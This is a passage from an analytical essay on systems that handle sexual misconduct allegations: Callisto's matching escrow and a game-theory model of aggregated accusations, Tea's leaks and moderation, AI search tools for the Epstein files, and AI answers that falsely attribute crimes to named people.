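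Manipulation is a more serious problem. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026), who interviewed DeTomasi, report that assailants often enter their own social media accounts. A man who does this creates a match with anybody who has accused him. If Callisto called both parties, he would learn that someone had named him, so the lawyers have to check each entry before they contact anyone. In 2018 Callisto planned to keep out malicious users by admitting only people it had invited. Now that anyone with a college email address can join, the lawyers have to catch more of them.

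Other designs protect against this differently, but have drawbacks. SATE, a system Rajan and colleagues discuss, makes users register with an authority that checks their identity. Callisto rejected this because the authority would know who was likely to be reporting an assault. SATE also lets accusers choose how many matching reports they want before anyone reads theirs, whereas Callisto always uses two, partly to spare distressed people a decision they have little basis for making. *Cryptography for #MeToo* proposes a protocol that would also protect the accused's confidentiality and make false accusations traceable.

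### What Callisto's figures show

Nearly all the published figures come from Callisto, and the rest come from the New York Health Foundation, a charity that funded it. The table combines the foundation's grant summary, Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report* and website, and DeTomasi's interview.

| Version and period | Use | Entries that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Callisto Campus, 2015 to 2018 | 10,506 visitors, or 9.1% of undergraduates with access | 10% |
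| Callisto Campus, 2017–18 | Accusers sent 13.7% of completed records to the college and entered 30.1% for matching | 15% |
| Callisto Campus, 2018–19 | 3,528 visitors, 280 records, 87 entries for matching | not given |
| Callisto Vault, two-year pilot from autumn 2021 | about 45 campuses | 15% |
| Callisto Vault, since October 2023 | accounts in 49 states | not given |

The 87 entries are much more likely to be everything that went into the escrow than to be repeat perpetrators, which is how the New York Health Foundation describes them. They were 31% of the 280 records, almost the same share that accusers had entered for matching a year earlier. If 15% of them matched, that would be about 13 entries, concerning about six people.

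Without the number of entries, a percentage also doesn't show how many repeat offenders Callisto has found. Callisto reports matches between people on opposite coasts and matches involving more than two accusers, which a single college's complaints office would probably have missed.

The match rate depends as much on how many victims use the system as on how many offenders repeat. Callisto says that repeat offenders commit 90% of campus assaults and average six each. Suppose every offender has six victims and each victim has a 3% chance of making an entry, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the other five has named the same man is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. If 10% of victims made entries, the chance would be 41%. A match rate of 15% would then mean that only about a third of entries named offenders with six victims.

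DeTomasi says that holding offenders accountable after two assaults instead of six would cut campus assaults by 59%. The figure seems to come from an older study by Lisak and Miller, in which repeat offenders committed 90.8% of rapes and averaged 5.8 each. Stopping them all after the second would prevent 3.8 of every 5.8 rapes, or 66%, and 90.8% of that is 59%. But Callisto could achieve this cut only if the first two victims both made entries and somebody then stopped the offender. If each victim has a 3% chance of making an entry, both will do so in fewer than one in a thousand cases.

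In a survey at Stanford, only 9% of students knew that Callisto was available, according to The Stanford Daily's *Callisto Campus, tool for documenting sexual assault at colleges, discontinued* (2020). The same article reports that Callisto announced it would delete all records when it retired the campus version. It could not warn the people who had written them, because it kept no list of its users. After protests from students and a law professor, Callisto kept the records. An escrow has to hold reports for years to find a match, so it can fail if it loses its records or runs out of money, even if its encryption is never broken.

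The academic report also says that victims who visited Callisto's site were six times as likely to report their assault as those who did not. People who look up a reporting website are probably already thinking about reporting, so the comparison can't show that the site caused the difference. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger repeat the figure in a journal article, but they cite Callisto for it, so Callisto is still the only source.

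Nobody has published how many matches led to a complaint, an expulsion or a conviction. DeTomasi explained in 2023 that the encryption prevents Callisto from knowing who its matched users are, and that it was looking for a secure way to survey them. In user surveys reported in Callisto's *Our Impact*, 75% said they felt better emotionally after using the platform, but this does not show that anyone stopped an offender. Doleac (2026), in *A Terrible Human Problem*, expects the system to help, partly because accusers may come forward if they think that doing so will stop a repeat offender, but she gives no results.

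### Two weak cases or one strong one

Two matched accusers usually describe two different assaults, so a college or court that hears them together must decide whether it may combine the accusations. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) begins with an example that seems to favour combining them. A court convicts people whose probability of guilt is above 0.9. One defendant faces two accusations, each of which is true with probability 0.8, independently of the other. The probability that both are false is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so he has committed at least one of the offences with probability 0.96. Another defendant faces a single accusation, which is true with probability 0.91.

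| | First accusation | Second accusation | At least one offence | Aggregate rule | Distinct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accused twice | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.96 | convict | acquit |
| Accused once | 0.91 | none | 0.91 | convict | convict |

The aggregate rule is based on the probability that the defendant did at least one of the things alleged, even if nobody can tell which. Criminal courts generally use the distinct rule, which requires at least one specific accusation to meet the standard of proof by itself. Here, the distinct rule acquits the defendant who is more likely to have done at least one of the things alleged.

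The gap can be much wider. Suppose we know that a man harassed at most one of two colleagues, with probability 0.495 for each. The probability that he harassed one of them is then 0.99. Under the distinct rule and a standard of 0.5, a court would acquit him but convict someone who faced a single accusation and whose probability of guilt was 0.51. The legal scholars Harel and Porat have argued for using the aggregate rule in some court cases. Schauer and Zeckhauser think that adding up weak accusations is often justified outside the courts, for instance when a company disciplines a manager.

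Pei and Strulovici object that these arguments treat the probabilities as fixed. Knowing which rule will apply can change who offends and who reports.

### How one accuser behaves

Suppose a manager could harass an employee, Ana, when nobody else is there. He would gain something from harassing her but lose much more if the company fired him. Ana knows what happened and decides whether to accuse him. She wants him fired if he is guilty, but she faces retaliation if she accuses him and he keeps his job. She may also like or dislike him for unrelated reasons, and a strong enough grudge could lead her to accuse him falsely. The company knows only whether she has accused him, and it fires him if the probability that he is guilty meets its standard of 0.9.

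Pei and Strulovici look for an equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. The manager can't always offend, because an accusation would then be sure to get him fired. He can't always behave well either, because the company would then disbelieve every accusation and he could offend safely. So he offends sometimes, and an accusation sometimes gets him fired. When the punishment is very heavy, even a small chance of it deters him, so in equilibrium an accusation rarely succeeds. Ana would therefore usually face retaliation for accusing him, so she does it only with a strong motive.

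Oddly, this makes her accusation more convincing. Suppose grudges follow a bell curve, and having been harassed moves Ana as much as one standard deviation of grudge. These are invented figures:

| Situation | Harassed employees who accuse, per 100,000 | Others who accuse, per 100,000 | How many times likelier if harassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk of retaliation | 15,866 | 2,275 | 7 |
| High risk of retaliation | 135 | 3.2 | 43 |
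| High risk, but harassment adds only a tenth as much motive | 135 | 97 | 1.4 |

Few people have an extreme grudge, so when making an accusation is very risky, nearly everyone without a real grievance stays silent. Most harassed employees stay silent too, but the accusations that are still made are strong evidence.

This also determines how common harassment is. In equilibrium, an accusation raises the company's belief that the manager is guilty to exactly 0.9, its standard for firing, which is why it fires the manager only some of the time. A belief of 0.9 is odds of nine to one, so if an accusation multiplies the odds of guilt by 43, the odds beforehand were 9 / 43, and about 17% of such managers offend. As the punishment grows without limit, accusations become perfectly informative and harassment disappears.

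### Why adding up accusations can ruin them

The manager now has a second employee, Beth, whom he could also harass alone. Ana and Beth must each decide whether to report him without knowing what the other experienced or will do. The company uses the aggregate rule, and the punishment is heavy.

1. One accusation can't get the manager fired. If it could, two accusations would make it certain, because each one raises the probability that he did something. The danger would then deter him completely, the company would stop believing accusations, and he would be free to offend again. In equilibrium he can lose his job only when both women accuse him, and even then he sometimes keeps it.
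2. The manager limits himself. If he harasses only Ana, Beth has nothing to report, and he is fairly safe. If he harasses both, two accusations become much more likely. So he harasses at most one of them.
3. Ana fears standing alone. If he has harassed her, she can work out that he has probably left Beth alone. Beth is then unlikely to accuse him, and Ana would suffer retaliation for nothing. If he has not harassed Ana, he may have harassed Beth, so Beth is likelier to accuse him and a false accusation by Ana is safer.
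4. The accusations lose their link to the facts. Being harassed gives Ana a reason to accuse him and at the same time tells her that nobody will back her up. As the punishment grows, these two effects come closer and closer to cancelling out.

The last row of the table shows the effect. A guilty manager has harassed only one of the two women, so the other's accusation is equally likely whether he is guilty or innocent, and it is not evidence either way. Together, the two accusations multiply the odds of guilt by 1.4. For the odds to end at nine to one, they must have started at 9 / 1.4, which means about 87% of such managers offend. In the limit 90% do, which equals the standard of proof, so the two accusations add no information.

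The problem gets worse with more potential victims. With ten employees and a heavy enough punishment, the company fires the manager only if all ten accuse him. Each employee is then more likely to accuse him than Ana was when she was alone, but a larger share of the accusations are false.

Under the distinct rule, Beth's accusation can't make up for weakness in Ana's. Each accusation adds the same amount to the manager's risk, so he decides separately whether to harass each woman, and Ana can't infer from her own harassment what happened to Beth. Their accusations are as informative as Ana's was alone, and harassment becomes rare. But the company must sometimes keep a manager it believes is almost certainly guilty of something. Pei and Strulovici doubt that companies and political parties, which face pressure to act, could stick to this rule.

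### Why a milder punishment can work better

If a company can't avoid adding up accusations, Pei and Strulovici suggest a lighter penalty. With an intermediate penalty, which doesn't deter the manager completely, a single accusation can be enough to get him punished, and a second adds less to his risk than the first. A manager who has harassed Ana then has little more to lose by harassing Beth, so he tends to harass both or neither.

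Ana can now draw the opposite conclusion. If he has harassed her, he has probably harassed Beth too, and Beth will probably speak. If he hasn't harassed Ana, a false accusation from her would probably be the only one. Fear of retaliation now discourages false accusers more than true ones, and if retaliation is severe enough, harassment can become very rare. This runs against the economist Gary Becker's argument that the largest possible punishment is the cheapest deterrent.

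The remedy leaves fewer guilty managers, but each harasses more people. It also requires a penalty within a certain range, which depends on how much the manager gains from offending, and nobody can measure that gain.

Uber's ban after three notations on a driver's record resembles the aggregate rule. A driver who knew about the ban and wanted to keep working might stop after the second notation. By the reasoning above, measures that start at the first complaint and increase gradually should harm the quality of reports less than a sudden ban at the third.

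### What the result depends on

Pei and Strulovici proved their results mathematically and did not test them on real accusations. Several of their assumptions matter a great deal.

The manager knows the rule, foresees how accusers will react and holds back accordingly. Offenders who act on impulse, or who do not think they are doing anything wrong, as DeTomasi believes of many students, would not limit themselves to one victim, so their victims would have no reason to think they are alone. The surveys Callisto cites suggest that many offenders do repeat. But most of those offenders expected never to face a complaint, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do if two reports could get them expelled.

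The accusers in this model care mainly about the outcome, but Pei and Strulovici also studied people who get some satisfaction from telling the truth, whether or not anyone acts on it. If that satisfaction is a tenth as large as the harm from retaliation, an accusation under the aggregate rule and a standard of 0.9 is at most 1.14 times as likely from a victim as from anyone else. If it is half as large, the limit rises to 2.6, and at eight tenths it rises to 45. So the gloomy result depends on accusers valuing honesty little compared with what they risk. Many real accusers, including some of Callisto's users, say they came forward to protect others, but the model suggests that this motive may not help. If Ana cares about Beth, her decision depends more on what she thinks happened to Beth, which in equilibrium makes her accusation even less informative.

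Testimony is the only evidence here. In cases where a message, door log or trip record can confirm one of the accusations, that accusation may meet the standard on its own.

The problem remains if accusers speak one after another, if the manager's opportunities vary and only he knows them, or if the company punishes accusers whose claims later prove false. It also remains in part if some managers would never offend. Two accusations then help to separate these managers from the rest, but if the share of managers willing to offend is below the probability of guilt that the standard of proof requires, all of those willing to offend do so.

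### Whether sealing reports solves this

Pei and Strulovici doubt that sealing reports solves the problem, even though it seems to remove the fear of being the only accuser, which causes it. If nobody sees an accusation until there are two, a person with a grudge can accuse someone without risk, so the system misses fewer offenders but produces more false accusations. If reports might leak, some of the fear remains and their original result still applies.

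In Callisto, however, an accuser risks nothing by making an entry but takes a risk if she acts on a match. If she wants a college or the police to intervene, she still has to complain under her own name and face the accused. A match gives a person with a grudge only a conversation with a lawyer, who may recognize the grudge. This should screen out some false accusers, though nobody has measured how many.

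Existing estimates of false reports are also less reassuring for a system like Callisto. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger cite a range of 2% to 10% for reports of sexual assault at American universities and argue that the many unreported assaults are the greater failure. They are probably right today. But those estimates come from people who reported despite the difficulty, and a system that makes accusing easier may attract a different mix of true and false accusations.

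Low usage is a problem for any escrow, and distrust makes it worse. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) points out that one victim's trust isn't enough, because the escrow can't match reports that other victims never file. This is one reason for Callisto to be independent of colleges, which students may suspect of protecting a star athlete or a famous professor.

### Is one accuser not enough?

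Keith Hiatt, who directed a technology programme at Berkeley's Human Rights Center, criticised Callisto on different grounds, telling the *New York Times* that matching might entrench the attitude that "women need to have corroborating evidence to be believed". Pei and Strulovici quote this as a concern close to their own. A system that opens a report only when a second one arrives does seem to give the first no weight until then.

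DeTomasi agrees that one accusation should be enough ("It should only be able to take one", she told Harris), but she believes that in practice people who know the accused will believe him. Callisto's defence is that it connects people without deciding guilt. It does not count two entries as proof or one as insufficient, and an accuser can go to the police or the college alone, before or after making an entry. Callisto says it is not a reporting service, and the accusers decide whether to take any formal step after a match.

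That answer holds for Callisto itself, but a college that knows about the system could come to expect a match and doubt any accuser who comes forward without one. With so few users, the absence of a match means almost nothing. Callisto at least can't tell a college who has failed to match, because its staff can't read the entries.

An AI system that held sealed reports could easily lose this separation. If it automatically removed a person on the second report, it would turn a way of finding witnesses into the aggregate rule with a heavy punishment. An accused person who entered his own name, as some do in Callisto, could trigger his own removal. A human should check the reports first, as Callisto's lawyers do, and treat a match as a reason to investigate.

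Matching can also make an investigation harder. Accusers may compare memories once the lawyers introduce them, and their later accounts are then no longer independent. The optional Incident Log can keep a time-stamped account from before the introduction, but a person in distress may well make the five-minute matching entry and leave the longer account for later. Asking each matched accuser to write down what happened before learning anything about the other would preserve independent accounts, the strongest evidence a match can offer.

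## Tea and the Epstein files: raw allegations that anyone can search

Callisto lets nobody read a report until a second accuser has named the same person. Tea, an American app on which women post about men they have dated, shows a report to other users without waiting for a second one. Volunteers have built AI tools that let anyone search by name or face through the US Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender who died in 2019.

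### How women warn each other on Tea

A woman who joins Tea uploads a selfie, and the company checks that she is a woman. According to Common Sense Media's *Parents' Guide to Tea Dating Advice*, she then sees photographs of men in her area, each with comments and a count of red and green flags. She can anonymously search for a man by first name or post about one. The app's own description, which appears in NowSecure's *Tea Dating Advice*, also lists background checks, criminal record and court searches, phone number lookups, offender maps and an image search to catch people using someone else's pictures.

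The argument for Tea, as for informal warnings in general, is that few of a man's earlier dates will have complained about him formally. Uber's study of earlier complaints about its drivers suggests that even minor warnings can be useful. But nobody seems to have measured how often a post on Tea has kept a woman from harm.

A woman using Tea learns less from the flags than from the comments. Fike (2026), in *The Internet Has Turned Every Bad Date into a 'Red Flag'*, describes a paper arguing that the term now covers everything from real harm to ordinary disappointment. Six red flags could mean that a man hit six women or that six women found him boring. Users also add flags to other women's posts, so some flags may come from people who never met him.

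The idea for Tea came from "Are We Dating the Same Guy?", a network of more than 200 Facebook groups with over 7 million members. 404 Media's *How Tea's Founder Convinced Millions of Women to Spill Their Secrets* reports that accounts promoting Tea spammed these groups. Two of them posted the same reply, two weeks apart, to questions about different men, saying that the man looked familiar and that the writer thought someone had posted him on Tea. These replies advertised Tea by hinting that a particular man had something to hide. 404 Media could not establish who was behind the accounts, and Tea's own records did not list them among its paid promoters.

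### Three leaks in one summer

Women who warn others this way have reason to want anonymity. The organiser of the Facebook groups told 404 Media that a man had thrown a rock through a window of her family's home to make her stop. Other men worked together on the messaging service Telegram to reveal members' identities. One man sued after a member called him "clingy" and a "psycho".

Tea reached the top of Apple's app chart in July 2025, when it claimed 1.6 million users, and soon afterwards it claimed 7 million. In late July it had two security breaches. The first exposed users' selfies and identity documents, which members of 4chan, an anonymous forum, used to humiliate the women. Tea said the data was more than two years old. 404 Media's *A Second Tea Breach Reveals Users’ DMs About Abortions and Cheating* reported that the second breach had made over a million private messages accessible,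 some of them written the week before. Reporters easily identified some of the women from the phone numbers, names and social media accounts in their messages. The messages also accused men by name, so the breach exposed accusations that women had made only in private.

Tea partly shut down, according to the headline of Fortune's *Tea, the dating app designed to be safe for women* (2025). In August 404 Media found a third leak. Anyone who added "/admin" to the address of a Tea website could see the names, phone numbers and payment accounts of people paid to promote the app. Apple removed Tea and TeaOnHer, a copycat app for men, in October. 404 Media's *Apple Removes Women Dating Safety App from the App Store* attributes the removal to poor content moderation and privacy protection and too many complaints.

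Tea collected the selfies to keep men out, but men got in anyway. The company could have deleted each woman's picture after recording that she had passed the check, leaving no pictures to steal.

### A post the accused can't see

A man can't join Tea to read what women have written about him, so he usually learns of a post from someone else. *I Survived Tea App Edition*, a column in the student newspaper The Forest Scout, describes wondering whether the people posting are strangers or friends making jokes.

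When a man complains to Tea about a post, much depends on his wording. A woman who handled complaints for Tea in spring 2025 told 404 Media that when a complaint mentioned "defamation" or seemed to threaten legal action, she looked up the post and sometimes asked its author whether it was true and whether she had evidence. Some authors sent court documents and others only confirmed what they had written, and in both cases the posts stayed up. If an author did not answer in time, Tea could delete the post, and it kept no copy. The employee could not always see why one post stayed and another disappeared. She also said that the founder took over one complaint because he knew the man. She had quarrelled with the company about late pay, so she is not a neutral witness, but her account of the routine is specific.

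This routine kept a false post up if its author repeated the lie. It could also remove a true post because a frightened woman did not answer a message, and women who later searched for the man would not find it. Tea now says it has a process for disputed posts.

Some men pay to have posts removed. In 404 Media's *Company Helps Men Scrub Negative Posts About Them from Tea App*, the founder of one such service, Tea App Green Flags, says that he and his staff are men with Tea accounts. The service claims to have removed more than 2,500 posts for 759 clients. It charges from $1.99 to report one account to $79.99 to report 25, which suggests that it works by filing complaints about the women who post, though the founder would not explain his method. He says that anonymity "causes a cesspool of defamation" and that almost all his clients come to him about petty insults.

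His service refuses men whom several Tea users have accused of sexual assault, so a man with one such accuser could still become a client. If the service works as claimed, some men have paid to have warnings about them deleted, which makes the absence of a warning on Tea weaker evidence that a man is safe. A falsely accused man has few better options, because American law mostly protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

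### An AI opinion on the chat

Tea returned on 15 January 2026 as a website, according to CCStartup's *Tea app is back* (2026). An outside company now verifies new users, who submit a selfie video or a photo with a government ID. Global Dating Insights' *Tea App Relaunches With New AI Tools* reports that the Android app gained an AI dating coach, and that Red Flag Radar AI, a tool for analysing chats, was still to come. Tea's head of trust and safety said both would "supplement community insight".

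Such a tool may work like *Red Flag AI*, an app from another developer. The user uploads screenshots of a conversation, and the app looks for more than 20 kinds of warning sign, such as gaslighting and passive aggression. The user chooses which messages to upload, and the other person has no chance to explain a joke or supply missing messages. If she then posted the AI's finding on Tea beside her own opinion, readers would see two judgements based on the same few messages.

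Other companies vet dates without involving a community. SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Sep '26)* (2026) reports that a data broker has launched a service called Stud or Dud to do this. *A.I. Can Now Run Background Checks on First Dates* (Hayes, 2026), published the same month, describes a new service, possibly the same one, that uses AI to search public records about dates. Customers of such services can rarely tell when a result is wrong. While investigating websites that promise to expose unfaithful partners, a journalist at Indicator, a publication about online deception, was told that a partner he had invented was cheating.

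### Three and a half million pages

Congress ordered the release of the Epstein files in November 2025. The Department of Justice published more than 3 million pages on 30 January 2026, bringing the total to nearly 3.5 million. The material includes everything the public sent to the FBI on the subject, and the department warned that some of it may be fake. Reason's *How Thousands of Randos Like Me Landed in the Epstein Files* (2026) mentions a man who told the FBI he had witnessed the ritual sacrifice of babies. Agents concluded that his timeline made no sense, but his story is now in the same collection as sworn testimony.

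The department's site has a search box, but it warns that results may be unreliable for handwriting and some other material (Fortune, 2025). Volunteers built better search tools. Careful searching has been useful. University of Wollongong's *Epstein files reveal the power* credits online researchers with matching flight logs to public events days before the news media could. But a search tool can make mistakes at every step of turning scanned pages into a statement about a person.

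### From a scanned page to a name

The first step is text recognition, which converts a picture of a page into words. 404 Media's *Data Hoarder Uses AI to Create Searchable Database of Epstein Files* describes a language model that transcribed more than 8,100 files from an earlier release. Some transcripts were gibberish, probably because the originals were blurry. Misread names are harder to correct than other words, because a reader can guess a misspelled verb from its sentence but not a surname. One wrong letter can leave a person out of the search results or turn their name into someone else's.

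Next the software lists the people named on each page. According to its *Sourcing Methodology*, the large site Epstein Exposed links a document to a person only if their full name appears, not just their surname. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't separate two people with the same full name. The Epstein Index's *Methodology* describes a daily routine that merges entries with similar names. This corrects misspellings, but it could also combine the records of two different people.

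Even careful source labels can mislead readers. The Epstein Index puts uncorroborated claims from legal filings near the bottom of its evidence scale, just above rumours. But its highest level, "Court Record", covers depositions as well as verdicts. Although the site warns that this label does not mean a court has accepted the claim, a reader who sees it beside a name could easily mistake one person's testimony for a court's finding.

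### Twenty-two matches among one reporter's contacts

A programmer made a tool called EpsteIn that searches the Epstein files for the user's LinkedIn contacts. In 404 Media's *This Tool Searches the Epstein Files For Your LinkedIn Contacts*, a reporter tried it and got 22 matches. Many were probably namesakes, since some of the names were very common. One contact, listed only by a first name and an initial, had five hits. The tool comes with instructions to read the excerpts it supplies before drawing conclusions.

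Namesakes can outnumber real matches. Suppose a user has 1,000 contacts, of whom one appears in the files and 2% of the rest share a name with someone who does. The search would return about 21 people, and about 20 of them would be the wrong person. A perfect transcript would not prevent these false matches, because the names on the page are correct.

Others had similar surprises. In *Classy Cleon*, the newspaper humorist Drew Gallagher recounts searching for his own name and getting 1,100 results. The security expert Bruce Schneier found one incidental mention of himself and one of a rabbi who shares his surname but, as far as either knows, is not related to him. A reader commenting on Schneier (2026), *I Am in the Epstein Files*, reports appearing in 205 pages of software licences for an Apple product.

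### Matching faces

Face matching has the same problem, because one photograph is compared with thousands of others. In *Reverse Image Search for the Epstein Files*, another developer, rhowardstone, indexed 29,128 face images from the releases. At an invented error rate of one false match per 10,000 comparisons, searching with a photograph of someone who is not in the files would produce about three false matches on average. The developer warns that "false positives are normal" and that tiny faces on poor scans will not match reliably.

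Decoherence Media, a nonprofit investigative group, was more careful. Its co-founder explains in Indicator's *How researchers identified over 400 people in the Epstein files* that he chose cautious settings because it is better to leave someone unnamed than to misidentify them. Some false matches still got through, so he reviewed the doubtful ones and eventually looked through all 25,000 images himself. He removed women who showed signs of having been abused and did not try to name many other young women. The work took two months and about $200 of computing.

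Such checks matter because people tend to trust a match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a man whom police wrongly arrested for theft after a system matched him to a poor-quality surveillance image. The software was wrong, but the police also failed to follow a sound procedure.

### Why a count of mentions does not measure guilt

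Even a correct match often means little. The *Reason* article's author found his own name in the files because the FBI had included one of his articles, on a different subject, in a collection of press clippings. The Ankler found several musicians in a Ticketmaster marketing email that suggested concerts to Epstein. Victims, witnesses, lawyers and police officers are also in the files, and a victim's name appears more often than almost anyone else's in the records of a thorough investigation.

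Counting mentions makes this worse, because a caterer who sent Epstein a weekly invoice could appear in hundreds of documents, while a guest who assaulted a girl on a single visit might appear in two. FlowingData's *Jeffrey Epstein's network via 1.4m emails* (2026) reports that The Economist counted Epstein's emails and found that most were with staff and business partners. Epstein also sent one famous man many emails and got few replies, though the two met several times. A ranking by emails received would put this man near the top because Epstein wrote to him so often.

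Duplicate pages can inflate the numbers further. Michigan Public's *DOJ admits redaction errors in Epstein docs* (2026) notes that many of the released pages are duplicates. Epstein Exposed rates the link between two people as "moderate" if they share one or two documents and "strong" if they share three or more. A page that lists 20 names creates 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If the release contains that page three times and the site does not remove the copies, a single list produces 190 strong links.

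Two members of Congress picked out six men they believed the Justice Department was hiding, and one of the members cited the six on the House floor. CBS News reports that four of the men appeared on a list of 20 names that seemed to contain no allegations. The deputy attorney general said that some were "completely random people" chosen years earlier for an FBI lineup.

Some tools produce something close to a verdict. Epstein Exposed's *The Most Advanced AI for the Epstein Files* advertises a "prosecution readiness" score for each person, based on seven kinds of evidence, although the site's methodology says it draws no conclusions about anyone's guilt. O'Brien's *Jikipedia turns Epstein's emails into an encyclopedia of his powerful friends* describes another team's AI-written encyclopedia of Epstein's associates, whose entries include laws the person might have broken. Each entry warns that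 AI wrote it, and since February anyone can propose corrections, which administrators review, according to Fast Company. But accused people have to discover an entry before they can propose corrections, and by then readers may have copied it.

The lack of charges does not prove that everyone in the files is innocent. A Justice Department spokesperson, quoted in OPB's *After the release of the Epstein files* (2026), said the department had not prosecuted anyone else because no credible evidence showed that the crimes extended to Epstein's network. The department had faced heavy criticism over its handling of the files, and the *Reason* article mentions allegations by confirmed victims against additional men. Prosecutors also need proof beyond reasonable doubt to win a conviction. An allegation by a confirmed victim deserves investigation, unlike a mention in a newsletter.

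The release of the Epstein files has already harmed people who are accused of no crime. *Epstein Files Fuel Online Outrage at Figures With No Criminal Allegations* (Soave, 2026) describes an academic who had emailed Epstein about his research after Epstein's 2008 conviction. Strangers read an innocent remark in one email as advice on abusing children. He received death threats, and a protester demanded that his university dismiss him. One of the congressmen behind the release replied that people who stayed in touch with a known sex offender may deserve the damage to their reputations. That is a fair criticism of the contact the emails show, but it doesn't justify accusing the man of a crime that nobody alleges.

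### Victims in the search results

More than 500 lawyers and reviewers worked on the release, with instructions to black out anything that could identify victims. They still left at least 43 victims' names and dozens of nude photographs visible, according to news reports summarised in Brodkin (2026), *DOJ released Epstein files with dozens of nudes and victims' names*. The Independent's *Epstein files reveal sensitive private information despite redaction efforts* adds that police reports named victims who had never come forward.

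Search tools can worsen such mistakes. Michigan Public reports that in some cases a victim's first name was visible in one document and her surname in another. Someone reading on paper might never connect the two, but a search engine that groups related documents can connect them in a second. The department later withdrew some pages, but other people already had copies. The site Epstein Exposed publicly lists 866 deletions in one set of files so that nobody can alter the record unnoticed. Some of those deletions may have been attempts to protect victims, and the list could direct anyone with an old copy to those pages. The site has made its own redactions in only 1,567 of its 2.1 million documents.

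### Two databases, the same order of work

| | Tea | Search tools for the Epstein files |
|---|---|---|
| Where the material comes from | Anonymous posts by women | Case files, tips and Epstein's own emails |
| How a user identifies someone | First name and photograph | Full name or face |
| What the counts add up | Flags, from serious to trivial | Documents or links, possibly including copies |
| How the accused finds out | From someone else | By searching for their own name |
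| How the accused can respond | Complain to the company, or pay a removal service | Ask the site for a correction |
| Who else was exposed | The women who posted | Epstein's victims |

Tea and the Epstein tools both publish allegations first and check them later, if somebody complains. The author of a Tea post could answer questions about it. With the Epstein tools there is often nobody to ask, because the person who typed a list in 2005 or phoned in a tip may be impossible to find. Tea users have only a stranger's word, though, while users of the Epstein tools can usually open the original page.

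One person reading all 3.5 million pages at a minute a page would need about 29 years of full-time work, so a site could not check everything before publishing. But it could keep a name out of its profiles, lists and rankings until a person has confirmed who the name refers to and why it appears, while leaving the page itself available to researchers. Decoherence Media did roughly this with photographs. Tea could similarly hold a post that alleges a crime until someone has spoken to its author, and show less serious complaints without tallying them. That would delay some true warnings, and the company would need far more staff than one person running a script.

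## False criminal records in AI search answers and chatbots

Searching the Epstein files for a name usually returns a list of pages to read. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above many of its search results, answer directly, so readers may see no reason to open the pages below. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert in December 2025 because of one of these answers.

### The fiddler and the sex offender

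Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, has won three Juno Awards, Canada's main music prizes. He was due to play on 19 December for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, but the community searched for him on Google, showed him the results and cancelled the concert. In The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025), he says Google's AI Overview listed convictions for sexual assault, internet luring, assaulting a woman and attempting to assault a minor, and listed him on the national sex offender registry. According to Mixmag, he recalled the chief's message as "We can't have you in our community due to your past criminal convictions".

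The convictions belonged to someone else. Godin reports in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation* that the information concerned a person from Newfoundland, and MacIsaac has said that it came from online articles about a man with his surname. Those articles may have been accurate. A tenant-screening program made the same error with Chris Robinson, but it produced a low score, while the Overview described a criminal history in plain sentences.

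The First Nation publicly apologised to MacIsaac. Google Canada said it often changes its summaries to make them more helpful and uses its misreadings of web pages to improve the system. MacIsaac said he was afraid when he next went on stage, and that the same mistake at a border could have put him in jail.

MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026. According to a Canadian Press report carried by the radio station CKOM, he argued that Google had designed a defective product and knew, or ought to have known, that it could return false information. He said the company had neither apologised nor retracted the summary. He argued that a court would have punished Google if a human spokesperson had made the allegations, and that using software it created and controlled should not reduce its liability. Irish Examiner reports that he also blamed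 Google for "foreseeable republication", meaning other people passing the summary on.

Powless (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* that MacIsaac ended the lawsuit with a notice of discontinuance on 29 July 2026. The notice alone does not show whether he settled, ran short of money or came to doubt his chances. The case ended without a ruling on whether an AI Overview can defame somebody.

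### Invention and merging

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It said he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. No such crime had taken place, but the answer gave his real home town and the right number and sex of his children, so anyone who knew him slightly might have believed it.

In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf. It argued that OpenAI had broken the European rule that personal data must be accurate, and asked the authority to order the company to delete the answer, adjust its model and pay a fine. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb said the false information might still be in the model.

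Holmen's case is an example of invention, in which the model produces a statement that no source contains. A language model builds an answer from words that plausibly follow one another, so it can complete a sentence that begins "Arve Hjalmar Holmen is" even if it has learned almost nothing about the name. The result may resemble the kinds of text in which private people's full names usually appear. These include news reports of crimes, which may be why the invented statements so often allege crimes.

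MacIsaac's case involved merging information about different people. A search system collects pages that seem relevant to a query, and a model summarizes them. If some of the pages are about someone else, the summary can attribute that person's criminal record to the person the user asked about.

AI systems can also confuse people who have different names. James Keene, an American author, pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and earned a pardon by helping the FBI gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. His memoir became the television series *Black Bird*. In 2025 AI Overviews described Keene as serving life without parole for the murders of three women, and one gave his location as Butner, North Carolina. Hall has a life sentence and has served it in Butner, so the system probably attributed Hall's record to Keene. It cited a Wikipedia article that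 did not contain the false statements.

| Person and system | False statement | Likely mechanism | Who saw it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holmen, ChatGPT | Murdered two of his sons | Invention | Holmen | Complaint to Norway's regulator |
| Mark Walters, ChatGPT | Embezzled from a gun rights group | Invention | One journalist | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| MacIsaac, AI Overview | Convicted of sex offences | Merging | The First Nation that had booked him | Lawsuit discontinued, July 2026 |
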